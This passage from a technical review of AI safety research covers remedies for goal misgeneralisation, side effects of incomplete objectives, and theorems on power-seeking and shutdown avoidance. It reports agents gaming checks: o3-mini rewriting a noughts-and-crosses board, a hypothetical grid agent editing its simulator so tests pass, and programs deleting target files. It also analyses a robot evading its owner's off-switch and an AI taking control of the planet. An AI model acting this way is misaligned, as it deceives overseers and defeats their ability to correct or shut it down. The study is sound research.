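where G(π, Λ) is the average regret of policy π over a distribution of levels Λ. Training looks for the policy with the lowest regret in its own worst case, which is why the objective is known as minimax regret. Theorem 2 of the study concerns a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible. After any shift to other levels that the adversary could have chosen, the average return of this policy is within ε of the best possible.

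The theorem assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε also has an average regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels, including the deployment distribution.

In the earlier example, ordinary training could stop at a policy that was within 0.01 of the optimum but fell 0.765 short in deployment. With minimax regret, the same tolerance allows a shortfall of at most 0.01. But the tolerance is much harder to meet, because the policy has to come within 0.01 of the best return in the worst case, not just on average. The guarantee also weakens if the adversary misses the worst levels or the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

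Nobody has to know what the proxy is, but the guarantee still depends on having separating levels to train on, with correct rewards.

Real adversaries find high-regret levels by trial and error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods for doing this. Prioritised level replay samples levels from the ordinary training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores those with the highest estimates for further training. ACCEL also makes small random edits to its stored levels and keeps the edited versions with high estimated regret.

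They tried both methods in three grid worlds, where the share of levels that distinguished the goals ranged from one in ten to one in 100,000. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1% of such levels, about a tenth of what ordinary training needed, and some succeeded with fewer. The most advanced combination, ACCEL with exact regret values, succeeded in all three worlds at every nonzero share they tested.

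Those exact values came from an algorithm that solved each level, which designers would rarely have for a real task. The practical alternative estimates regret by subtracting the agent's latest average return on a level from its highest return there. In the parcel room, a robot that has always gone to the door has never earned more than −1.00 with the parcel under the window. Its estimated regret is therefore −1.00 − (−1.00) = 0, although its true regret is 1.85, so the adversary does not choose this room even though the robot needs to train in it.

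Something similar seems to have happened in the world with keys and chests. Levels that separated the goals had few chests, so the agent rarely got a high return on them by chance. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training in this world.

The methods also struggled when separating levels were extremely rare. When there were none at the start, the methods could not find any, because the edits in the main experiments never turned an ordinary level into a separating one. With edits that did, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralisation even when it started with no separating levels.

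### Keeping several hypotheses about the reward

Regret-based training needs correct rewards on the new levels. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to do without these rewards in *CoinRun*. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, recording images but receiving no reward. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with the original training data and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one that fitted "get to the right" and another that fitted "get the coin".

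A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two hypothesised rewards. For another agent, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis and chose the image that showed the intended goal. That agent then trained for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the matching hypothesis as its reward.

| Agent | Share of levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| A simple script that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
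| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| Pursues the hypothesis a person chose | 71.70% |

The script is a useful comparison because an agent can hit the coin by accident. The agent with ordinary training beat the script by only 3.63 percentage points, and a single human choice raised that margin to 16.20 points. Some of the gain may come from practice on the new levels, which the ordinary agent never had. But the improved agent also turned back for a coin it had passed, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall.

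The idea of finding several explanations and then choosing between them came from image classification. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains one network with several outputs, called heads, which all have to fit the training labels but give independent predictions on new, unlabelled data. To pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

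randomly chosen labels from the new data, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next. With two heads, a gap of 0.5 and a 95% chance of success, that comes to 36 labels. With a gap of 0.1, it comes to 877. One answer was enough in CoinRun because the person saw a pair of images that already showed the difference between the hypotheses.

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) present ACE, a method for cases where a misleading cue matches the right one perfectly in training. ACE learns several concepts that fit the training data but disagree on new, unlabelled inputs. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that methods of this kind are highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled inputs.

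Disagreement among hypotheses also can't reveal a mistake they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that groups of reward models for language models share mistakes even when their members had different pretraining. It also cites an experiment by Gleave and Irving in which collecting new labels where the reward models were most uncertain worked no better than collecting them at random.

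### Feedback from a language model

A language model could take over from the person who chooses between goals. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried this in the maze where the cheese lies in or near the top right corner. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They trained an agent for 50 million steps with the ordinary reward, then showed samples of its behaviour to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and asked how its goal might fail to generalise. In 80% of queries, the model pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart.
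2. Following the model's suggestion, they ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, and asked the model to compare pairs of the resulting routes.
3. They trained a reward model to predict these preferences.
4. They trained the agent for another 25 million steps in the original mazes, using the learned reward instead of the ordinary one.

The researchers could have trained the agent directly in the new mazes, as in CoinRun, but they wanted a method for designers who have no reward function for the new situations or can't change the training environment.

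They repeated the experiment with different sizes of the region where the cheese could appear. Compared with ordinary training, the agent got more cheese in unfamiliar places for seven sizes and about as much for three. The gain was largest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, because the learned reward penalises going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, which never happens in those mazes. So even though the correction comes from a language model, this remedy also needs some training situations in which the goals lead to different behaviour.

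GPT-4 was better at judging routes through a maze than at finding them. It correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese in 77% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing, but it solved only 10% of the mazes itself, and those all needed three moves or fewer. This is encouraging for supervising agents at tasks the supervisor can't do. But judging a route in a small maze is simple, and GPT-4 tended to favour the second route in a pair, so the researchers had to ask about each pair in both orders.

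Model feedback has since become a better substitute for a reward function. The agents in *GoalLadder* (2025) learned from a single written instruction and the judgements of a model that can interpret images. They nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward. This is good evidence that such feedback can teach a task, but we can learn little from it about goal misgeneralisation, because an agent trained on the true reward can misgeneralise too.

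### Asking for help

An agent that has learned the wrong goal could avoid acting on it by asking an expert when a situation is unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun for *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent on levels with the coin always at the end and a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played the expert's levels and could ask the expert for the next action.

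In the first test, the agent asked for help whenever it was unsure, for example when its most probable action had a lower probability than was typical in training. It collected more coins than an agent that never asked. But it mostly asked after reaching the wall and finding no coin there, and rarely when it passed the coin in the middle of the level. Using a detector of unusual images to decide when to ask worked somewhat better, especially when the detector used the agent's internal activations instead of the raw image.

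However, asking the expert at random times worked better than asking when the agent was uncertain, and about as well as using the detector. The random requests were spread throughout the level, so the expert often stepped in before the agent had passed the coin.

To find out how much room there was for improvement, Trinh and colleagues used the levels with moved coins to train two policies for asking for help. Both did far better than every other method. The policy that saw the raw image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and in none when it was absent. The policy that saw only the agent's activations asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges. The activations therefore seem to contain no usable information about the coin, which would prevent the agent from reporting that the coin is in a strange place. This fits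 the earlier finding that the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random again did surprisingly well. In 10 environments, a policy trained with access to the expert and the test conditions did substantially better, so the simple rules for when to ask were a large part of the problem. The benchmark also covers broader shifts than goal misgeneralisation, such as a change in the difficulty of CoinRun levels.

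Danesh and colleagues also had to choose how readily each agent should ask for help without seeing the new situations. They simulated those situations on the training levels, using a weakened agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. This worked well in most environments, but it requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do in the new situations.

Formal guarantees also exist for agents that ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, in general, an agent either asks a mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, meaning a mistake that nobody can repair. The agent can avoid both outcomes if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless.

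*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also have to earn reward. Regret is the gap between the mentor's total reward and the agent's when both start from the same state. Over T steps, regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than T, so average regret and the rate of asking approach zero. This holds even if some mistakes are permanent and the agent never visits the same state twice.

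The proof relies on local generalisation, meaning that the agent can apply what it learned in one state to similar states, but less reliably as the states become less similar. Learning can also be slow. The bound on regret after T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. To halve the guaranteed average regret, an agent needs about 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about 4 million times as many when n is 10.

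Local generalisation could fail in CoinRun. The coin takes up few pixels, so two images may look almost identical even when the agent should turn back in one and run on in the other. The measure of similarity has to depend on the features that matter to the intended goal, but an agent that has learned a proxy may have ignored those features.

### Policies that people can read

People could also look for the proxy in the policy itself. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree instead of a neural network. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether there is lava directly ahead. Other methods train a network and then fit a tree to it, but the tree may behave differently from the network, so someone reading the tree could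 be checking the wrong policy.

Marton and colleagues trained a decision tree to control an agent in a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent reached the goal every time. When they read the tree, they found that it kept an empty square on the agent's left, which made the agent follow the wall, and avoided stepping into lava, but had not learned to look for the goal. As they expected, the agent got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. They then retrained the tree with both in random places, and the new tree identified the goal and moved the agent to it.

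Getting stuck looks more like a capability failure than the skilful pursuit of a wrong goal, so this is a weaker example of goal misgeneralisation than CoinRun. It still shows that someone can find a shortcut before it causes a failure. The reading only found the fault, and more varied training fixed it.

SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average, few enough for a person to read. But on a simulated moon landing, the tree scored −57, while an ordinary neural network scored 241. Marton (2026) acknowledges in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that tree-based models have significant limitations with images and text, which many of the most capable agents work with.

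### When nobody anticipated the shift

Minimax regret can protect against a shift that nobody thought of, if the adversary could have produced it. If the adversary can put the parcel anywhere in the room, the designer doesn't have to think of the window. But if it can only produce rooms with one parcel, Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee anything about what the robot will do when it finds two. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that can tell training from real use, if the clue it relies on never appears in the levels the adversary can choose.

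Keeping several hypotheses could help outside that range, because an agent can collect unlabelled images after deployment and notice when its hypotheses start to disagree. This works only if one of the hypotheses is right and someone answers the agent's questions. Reading the policy doesn't require predicting the shift either. A person can see that a decision tree never checks where the goal is, even if they don't know where the goal will move, but this is practical only for small policies.

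Asking an expert at random times depends least on foresight, because the agent doesn't have to recognise that anything has changed. But the expert must know what to do in the new situation, and spends time answering even when nothing is wrong. The agent also acts alone between questions. This matters little if the parcel robot is walking to the wrong place and can turn round, but if it makes an irreversible mistake before it asks, the answer comes too late to help.

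## Why do side effects appear when the objective or the world gets wider?

Better training can help an agent learn the goal that its reward describes, but that does nothing for a vase that the reward leaves out. Chess programs also ignore everything outside their objective, and nobody worries about what they might break. This is because a board game fixes four things that are open in a house, an office or a computer network:

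- the actions a player may take
- the facts that matter
- the point at which play ends
- what counts as success.

Opening any one of them gives the same search procedure new things to select, even if nobody changes a line of it.

### Opening up a board game

AlphaZero's search tree contains only legal moves, so the program cannot win by an action outside the game, such as unplugging its opponent. A 1997 contest at the University of Texas at Austin widened the permitted actions only slightly, by playing five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by repeatedly varying the best performers, describes an entry that won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and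 crashed, which forfeited the match. The winning entry was an evolved network that didn't search ahead, but a tree search that could predict the crash would have picked the same move.

Language-model agents can take many more actions. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), models had to win at noughts and crosses in an environment that also let them alter the game. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the board so that it already had two in a row. Another response changed the code so that a full board counted as a win. The o3-mini examples came from prompts labelled "creative" and "evil", so they are evidence that a model can choose such actions, but not that it does so by default.

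Side effects can also appear when the set of facts that matter gets wider. Suppose a robot arm moves real chess pieces, with a glass of water beside the board and a clock running. The legal moves and the objective are unchanged, but the arm can reach its rook half a second sooner by knocking over the glass. If the time saved raises the estimated value of the position from 0.6000 to 0.6001, the search will choose the path that knocks it over.

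A chess game also ends with a result, whereas Tetris has no winning position and continues until the player loses. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Tom Murphy, 2013) presents a program that plays Nintendo games by trying button presses and favouring those that raise certain numbers in the game's memory. In Tetris, it piled up bricks almost at random for the easy points. When the screen was full, it paused the game and left it paused, because it would have lost as soon as play resumed.

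An ending can cause trouble too, because a planner gives no weight to anything that happens after it stops counting. The parcel robot's episode ends when it reaches the parcel. If it has left the front door open on the way, the heating bill comes later and costs it nothing. (An agent whose task never ends has a different incentive, to secure whatever will be useful later, which is the subject of the theorems on power-seeking.)

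Finally, no chess move can change what counts as checkmate. Outside games, success is usually judged by a measurement, and the agent may be able to interfere with it. In another anecdote from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, researchers scored evolving programs on how closely their output matched some target files. One program deleted the files, after which every program received a perfect score.

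*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. Loosening the thresholds both games the score and makes a blackout more likely, so reward hacking and side effects are not as easy to tell apart here as they were in the parcel room.

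No program could search an open world the way AlphaZero searches a board. Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, points out that AlphaZero knows exactly what the board will look like after each move, whereas a robot in an unfamiliar building has a nearly infinite choice of actions and doesn't know where the obstacles are. Stein's team instead gave a simulated robot a few abstract actions to plan with. Each action was to explore beyond one edge of the known map, with two possible outcomes, reaching the destination or not. The robot arrived much sooner than one that treated all unknown space as empty.

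This kind of abstraction makes planning feasible by discarding whatever the task doesn't need. A model with only those two outcomes can't represent the robot interrupting a meeting in an office. A designer who wanted to penalise interruptions would have to add them to both the model and the objective.

### Variables left out of the objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a general version of this point in 2014 in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*. If a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

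Side effects appear because an optimiser will give up any amount of something its objective leaves out for any gain in something the objective includes. One of the evolved designs in the 2018 collection was a lens system that outperformed the previous best designs by a factor of two. It met the formal specification, which evidently didn't limit thickness, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick.

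Russell's "often" matters because an optimiser has a reason to push an ignored variable to an extreme only if doing so helps its objective. The parcel robot breaks a vase that stands in its way, but it gains nothing by crossing the room to break one in the corner. We therefore need to know when the ignored variables compete with the ones in the objective, and how much harm the competition does.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

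Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, answer this question for a simple model. They describe the state of the world by L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something people value. The model has four parts:

- The true utility U(s) of a state s rises with every attribute.
- A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so beyond some point having more of one thing means having less of another.
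- Each attribute i has a lowest possible value bᵢ.
- The agent maximises a proxy utility that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. (A proxy here is an objective that somebody gave the agent, not one it learned by mistake.)

The agent changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, until its proxy utility approaches the highest feasible value.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy ignores is at its lowest possible value. If one were still higher, the agent could lower it a little and use the resulting slack in the constraint to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. That would increase the proxy utility, so the agent would not yet have reached the maximum.

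Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. The four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3, diversity and well-being start at 6, and nothing can go below 0. True utility is 18. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, true utility can rise to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are both about 7.07 and the other two are 0, and true utility is only 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and optimisation eventually caused a loss of true utility in every case.

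Driving an attribute to its minimum isn't always a mistake. Suppose x and y can't be negative, their sum can't exceed 5, the true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The agent sets y to 5 and x to 0, which also maximises the true utility.

The second theorem identifies when a loss is certain. It uses a condition called compactness, which requires that for every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Compactness holds if and only if, for every u, every proxy that ignores at least one attribute, and every attribute k that it ignores, there is a threshold B such that true utility ends up no higher than u whenever bₖ is below B.

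Since u can be as low as one likes, the theorem allows unlimited losses. It applies to any optimisation method that keeps improving the proxy towards its maximum, whichever attributes the designers included. But the loss depends on how far an ignored attribute can fall.

### Neth's example and objections

The philosopher Sven Neth questions whether compactness is the right condition. The main example of Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, has two features, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, neither feature can go below 0, and a state is feasible if

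2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best feasible state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a true value of 6. The agent can first raise x to 3.58 without changing y. After that, it can raise x further only by lowering y.

| Beauty, y | Highest feasible happiness, x | True value, x + y |
|---|---|---|
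| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

In the last step the agent gives up one unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness. True value ends at about 4.25, down from 6 at the start. But if the world starts at (2, 2), where true value is 4, the same final state is an improvement.

Neth's first objection is that compactness holds from both starting points, so it can't explain why optimisation does harm in one case and good in the other. The theorem implies that optimisation would be harmful if an ignored feature could fall far enough, but in this example beauty can't fall below 0. If it could fall to −10, true value would end at about −5.7, which is worse than either starting point.

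The second objection is that compactness excludes reasonable measures of value. The condition fails if there is any limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces the true value x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1 but ranks the states in the same order. Optimising the proxy still moves the world from (3, 3) to a worse state, yet the theorem no longer applies.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

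- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest possible true utility, at least one ignored feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some ignored feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start.

Combined with the first theorem, Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy won't lead to the best feasible state, and Actual Balance implies that maximising the proxy will leave the world worse than before. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). Both conditions can hold even if there is a limit on how bad things can get, and Actual Balance requires only that states can be ranked from worse to better.

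The size of the loss also depends on what the outcome is compared with. Maximising happiness alone gives a true value 2.40 below the best feasible one. Compared with doing nothing, it loses 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) but gains 0.25 when starting from (2, 2). Neth points out that measuring the true value may take a lot of resources, and here the measurement would be worth up to 2.40.

Actual Balance is a better condition because it distinguishes the two cases, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. The first theorem already shows that the ignored features end at their minimum, so Actual Balance only adds that this would be worse than the present. Neth argues that it holds because the world is already "somewhat well-rounded", so sacrificing a feature entirely would do more harm than good. That is plausible for diversity or well-being on a large platform. In the parcel room, it depends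 on whether the owner would rather have the vase or the parcel. If the owner prefers the parcel, the robot has improved matters overall despite breaking the vase, though not as much as it could have.

As Neth acknowledges, these results also concern only where optimisation ends, not how soon things start to get worse. The first row of the table suggests a way to avoid the loss. If the agent leaves beauty at 3, true value can only rise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this, which is a theoretical argument for impact penalties. In practice, the agent would have to leave alone things that nobody had listed.

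### Including everything

A designer could try to leave nothing out of the objective. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that values every attribute people value, but may trade them off differently. The agent always chooses a point on the frontier where it can't increase one attribute without reducing another. Some agent of this kind will push the world to the worst point on that frontier, or as close to it as one likes.

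Neth's example shows that including everything we value in the proxy can help very little. Suppose the proxy is x + wy, where x is happiness, y is beauty, and w is the weight on beauty. For any w up to 1/19, the agent still ends at (4.25, 0), exactly as if the proxy had left beauty out. Moving away from that point, the agent at first gives up about 1/19 of a unit of happiness for each unit of beauty it gains, and the rate rises from there.

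An objective can also be right in almost every case and still lead to disaster. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two railway switches, with four possible settings. It values three of them as people do, but gives its highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. A powerful optimiser will choose that setting however accurate its other values are. Cross and colleagues emphasise that they prove only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

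Marklund and colleagues model an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. In this model, a safe objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about what people want. D is larger when safe outcomes are rarer, and p is the average probability that the agent could bring about the most achievable outcome if it tried. The objective must identify more than one safe outcome, because any single one may turn out to be impossible. If each outcome is achievable only one time in a million, the objective needs to identify around a million safe ones.

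The main weakness of this result is its assumption that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. A person who minds a broken vase will probably mind a broken lamp, so a designer can convey a lot with a few examples. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes within each group share a value, but the groups are still independent of one another. The bound is therefore probably too pessimistic for objectives learned from human judgements, though nobody has shown by how much.

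In the same model, an agent that acts at random is fairly safe, because serious damage takes competence. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network would fall over. Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitably limited agent can do better than the random agent even with a poor objective, while an unlimited one does worse.

### Would uncertainty make an agent cautious?

The forum post *AGI is likely to be cautious* disputes Russell's remark, arguing that extreme values are best only for an agent that knows its environment perfectly. A real agent could be wrong about the consequences of a drastic plan, so it should first gather knowledge and avoid steps it can't reverse.

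Commenters replied that gathering knowledge can be extreme too, since an agent might use a large share of the Earth's resources to build a better telescope. It could also take control of the planet without killing anyone, then take its time deciding what to do next. According to the post, caution would probably delay the danger without making human survival more likely. A sufficiently intelligent AI might store everyone's DNA and then no longer consider killing people irreversible.

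Another problem is that this kind of caution protects the vase only to the extent that the robot might need it later. In the parcel room, walking around the vase lowers the robot's reward by 0.10. Suppose the robot assigns a 1% chance to needing the vase for a later task worth 1. Keeping the vase whole is then worth only 0.01 on average, so the robot breaks it. If the chance were 20%, keeping it whole would be worth 0.20, and the robot would walk around it.

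Uncertainty can even encourage drastic action. Suppose a factory agent has to make exactly 15 widgets, and its penalty is the square of the error. The average penalty is then

(average output − 15)² + variance of output

Once average output is 15, the agent can improve its expected score only by reducing the variance. It might stockpile parts, buy spare machines or take control of its suppliers, and each would raise the score a little more.

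Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that fixed objectives will become untenable in real applications, because people can't specify them completely and correctly. He proposes machines that are uncertain about the true objective. Suppose the parcel robot thinks there is a 30% chance that its owner would deduct 0.50 for a broken vase. Breaking the vase then carries an expected deduction of 0.15, which is more than the robot loses by taking the detour, so it walks around the vase even though the vase is of no use to it. This works only if the robot considers that the vase might matter.

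### Do trained networks optimise that hard?

The theorems assume an agent that keeps optimising until its objective is close to the maximum. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights for a limited time and then stops, so it doesn't directly produce such an agent, and the finished network may never compare distant outcomes. For example, a language model trained to predict text doesn't try to make future text easier to predict, although that would reduce its errors. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that systems with fixed weights don't explicitly optimise an outcome-based objective in use, but they leave open when such systems might still behave as if they did.

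The harm a faulty objective does also depends on how the agent learns, which a theorem about the final optimum doesn't capture. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines policy gradient training, a method that makes highly rewarded outputs more probable. It proves that a policy can stall arbitrarily long around a mediocre output, even when the reward is correct. A reward that wrongly scores this output as poor can therefore speed up learning. Wrongly giving poor outputs a mediocre score can slow learning without causing reward hacking.

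This objection is weaker for agents that plan while they act, because they do compare outcomes. Their search is also limited, since MuZero's search, for example, favours actions that its network already rates highly. But selection can find extreme solutions even when the programs it selects do not plan. The program that deleted the target files did no planning, and the optimisation happened in the process that kept high-scoring programs.

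The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a trained agent will push every ignored variable to its limit, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it will cause ordinary side effects. The parcel robot breaks the vase to save two steps, and it could do so even if its policy were far from optimal.

### Where the two failures meet

Training can produce the same omission even when the designers leave nothing out of the objective. In Neth's example, the designers could include beauty, so that the reward is x + y. If they trained the agent's reward model, the part that scores predicted outcomes, only in situations where y happened to be 3, a model that learned x + 3 would predict every training reward perfectly.

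A planner that uses this model will choose the same plan as a planner whose designers forgot about beauty. Starting from (3, 3), it reduces y to 0, and the true value falls from 6 to 4.25. Training might instead have produced a model that learned x + y, because both models fit the data.

The two omissions need different remedies. Someone who reads the reward function can notice that beauty is missing in the first case, but will find nothing wrong in the second. Minimax regret training could fix the second omission by finding situations where y varies and the agent does badly, but it can't fix the first, because it calculates regret from the existing reward. If that reward leaves out the vase, a robot that breaks it on the shortest route has zero regret, so the adversary's objective does not favour training the robot further in that room.

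Adding the missing term may not be enough either. Suppose the designer deducts 0.50 for a broken vase, but trains the robot only in rooms where the vase stands safely in a corner. The deduction never occurs in training, so the robot learns nothing from it. When somebody later leaves the vase in its path, the robot may break it on the way to the parcel. The broken vase is then a side effect caused by goal misgeneralisation.

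## Do planning agents tend to seek power and avoid shutdown?

The parcel robot breaks a vase only if one stands in its path, but being switched off can stop an agent from finishing almost any task. Suppose the robot has taken two of its six steps around the vase when its owner reaches out to switch it off. If the owner succeeds, the robot's return is −0.10. If the robot spends two extra steps staying out of reach and then carries on, it gets the parcel after eight steps, for a return of 0.60. The reward function has no term for the switch, but a planner that could predict both outcomes would dodge its owner to get the higher return.

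The calculation would give much the same result if the robot were fetching coffee or sweeping the floor. The instrumental convergence thesis generalises this point. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to try to preserve themselves, keep their goals unchanged, think better, improve their technology and gain more resources, because these would improve their chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Later writers often group these aims under the term "power".

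Other researchers replied that expecting machines to seek power projects human instincts onto them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many environments the tendency follows from how the available choices are structured, without any such instinct.

### Counting reward functions

Suppose the robot stands in a hall with two exits. If it goes left, it switches off for good. If it goes right, it crosses a landing and can then enter the kitchen or the study and stay there. It has unlimited time and maximises its average reward, so only where it ends up matters. A designer can assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings in six ways.

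| Off | Kitchen | Study | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Kitchen |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Kitchen |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Study |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Study |

Two of the six favour switching off and four favour going right. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) makes the same count for Pac-Man, where the player can die at once or survive to eat a cherry or an apple.

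The particular numbers don't matter. If a reward function makes "off" the best ending, swapping the rewards of "off" and the kitchen produces one that favours the kitchen, and swapping those of "off" and the study produces one that favours the study. Each reward function that favours switching off therefore has two counterparts that favour staying on, and with 99 rooms it would have 99.

In the theorem, "most" refers to a count of the ways to reassign a reward function's rewards to the states. Turner and colleagues proved that, for any reward function, at least as many reassignments favour the branch with more lasting endings as favour the other branch. Turner and Tadepalli later proved that at least n times as many favour it if n suitable swaps exist. Neither result gives the probability that a designer will choose a particular reward function, or that training will instil it.

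### The symmetry condition and the definition of power

The swaps work because the right branch contains a copy of the left. Swapping certain pairs of states turns everything the robot could do after going left into something it could do after going right. If only the long-run average reward counts, the copy has to match only what the robot can keep doing forever, so any room where it can stay serves as a copy of "off". Shutdown is usually one state that the agent can't leave, and most environments have many other states where it could remain. Turner and colleagues conclude that, for most reward functions in such environments, the policies with the highest average reward avoid shutdown.

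With discounting, the timing has to match too. In the example, the robot is off after one step but needs two to reach a room. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5, the robot can't stop on the landing, and the rewards for "off", the landing and the two rooms are 10, 9.5, 8 and 0 in some order. Going left is then worth the reward for "off", and going right is worth the average of the landing's reward and the better room's. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, 14 favour switching off. If the robot could also stop on the landing, the right branch would contain an exact copy of the left, and 12 assignments would favour each direction. The theorem allows a tie like this for some reward functions, but it rules out a majority for switching off.

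Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward in s, and V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward that any policy could collect starting from s. E averages over a range of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control which state it is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

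If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the power of "off" is 1/2, the average of one such number. The power of the landing is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With n rooms it would be n/(n + 1). An action seeks power if it leads to states with more power than the alternative does, so going right seeks power. Actions that seek power are usually optimal for most reward functions, but Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

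They point out that their result also suggests that most reward functions favour leaving a vase whole, since breaking it closes off options. Yet the parcel robot breaks the vase because its reward function doesn't depend on it, which would hardly ever be the case if rewards were reassigned at random. The result counts a vast number of reward functions that depend on arbitrary details, whereas the ones people write leave most details out. What most reward functions favour is therefore poor evidence about any particular agent.

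The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement that policies be optimal. Their result applies to any decision-making procedure that is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings in the right way would switch its choice from one set of outcomes to the other. Even a robot that picked one of the three endings at random would stay on two times in three. The result doesn't apply to a robot built to switch off regardless of its settings, because that robot isn't retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods will be more retargetable, because a useful method can train agents for many different tasks. They also caution that a trained agent may not be optimising its reward at all.

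### Agents that learned their goal in training

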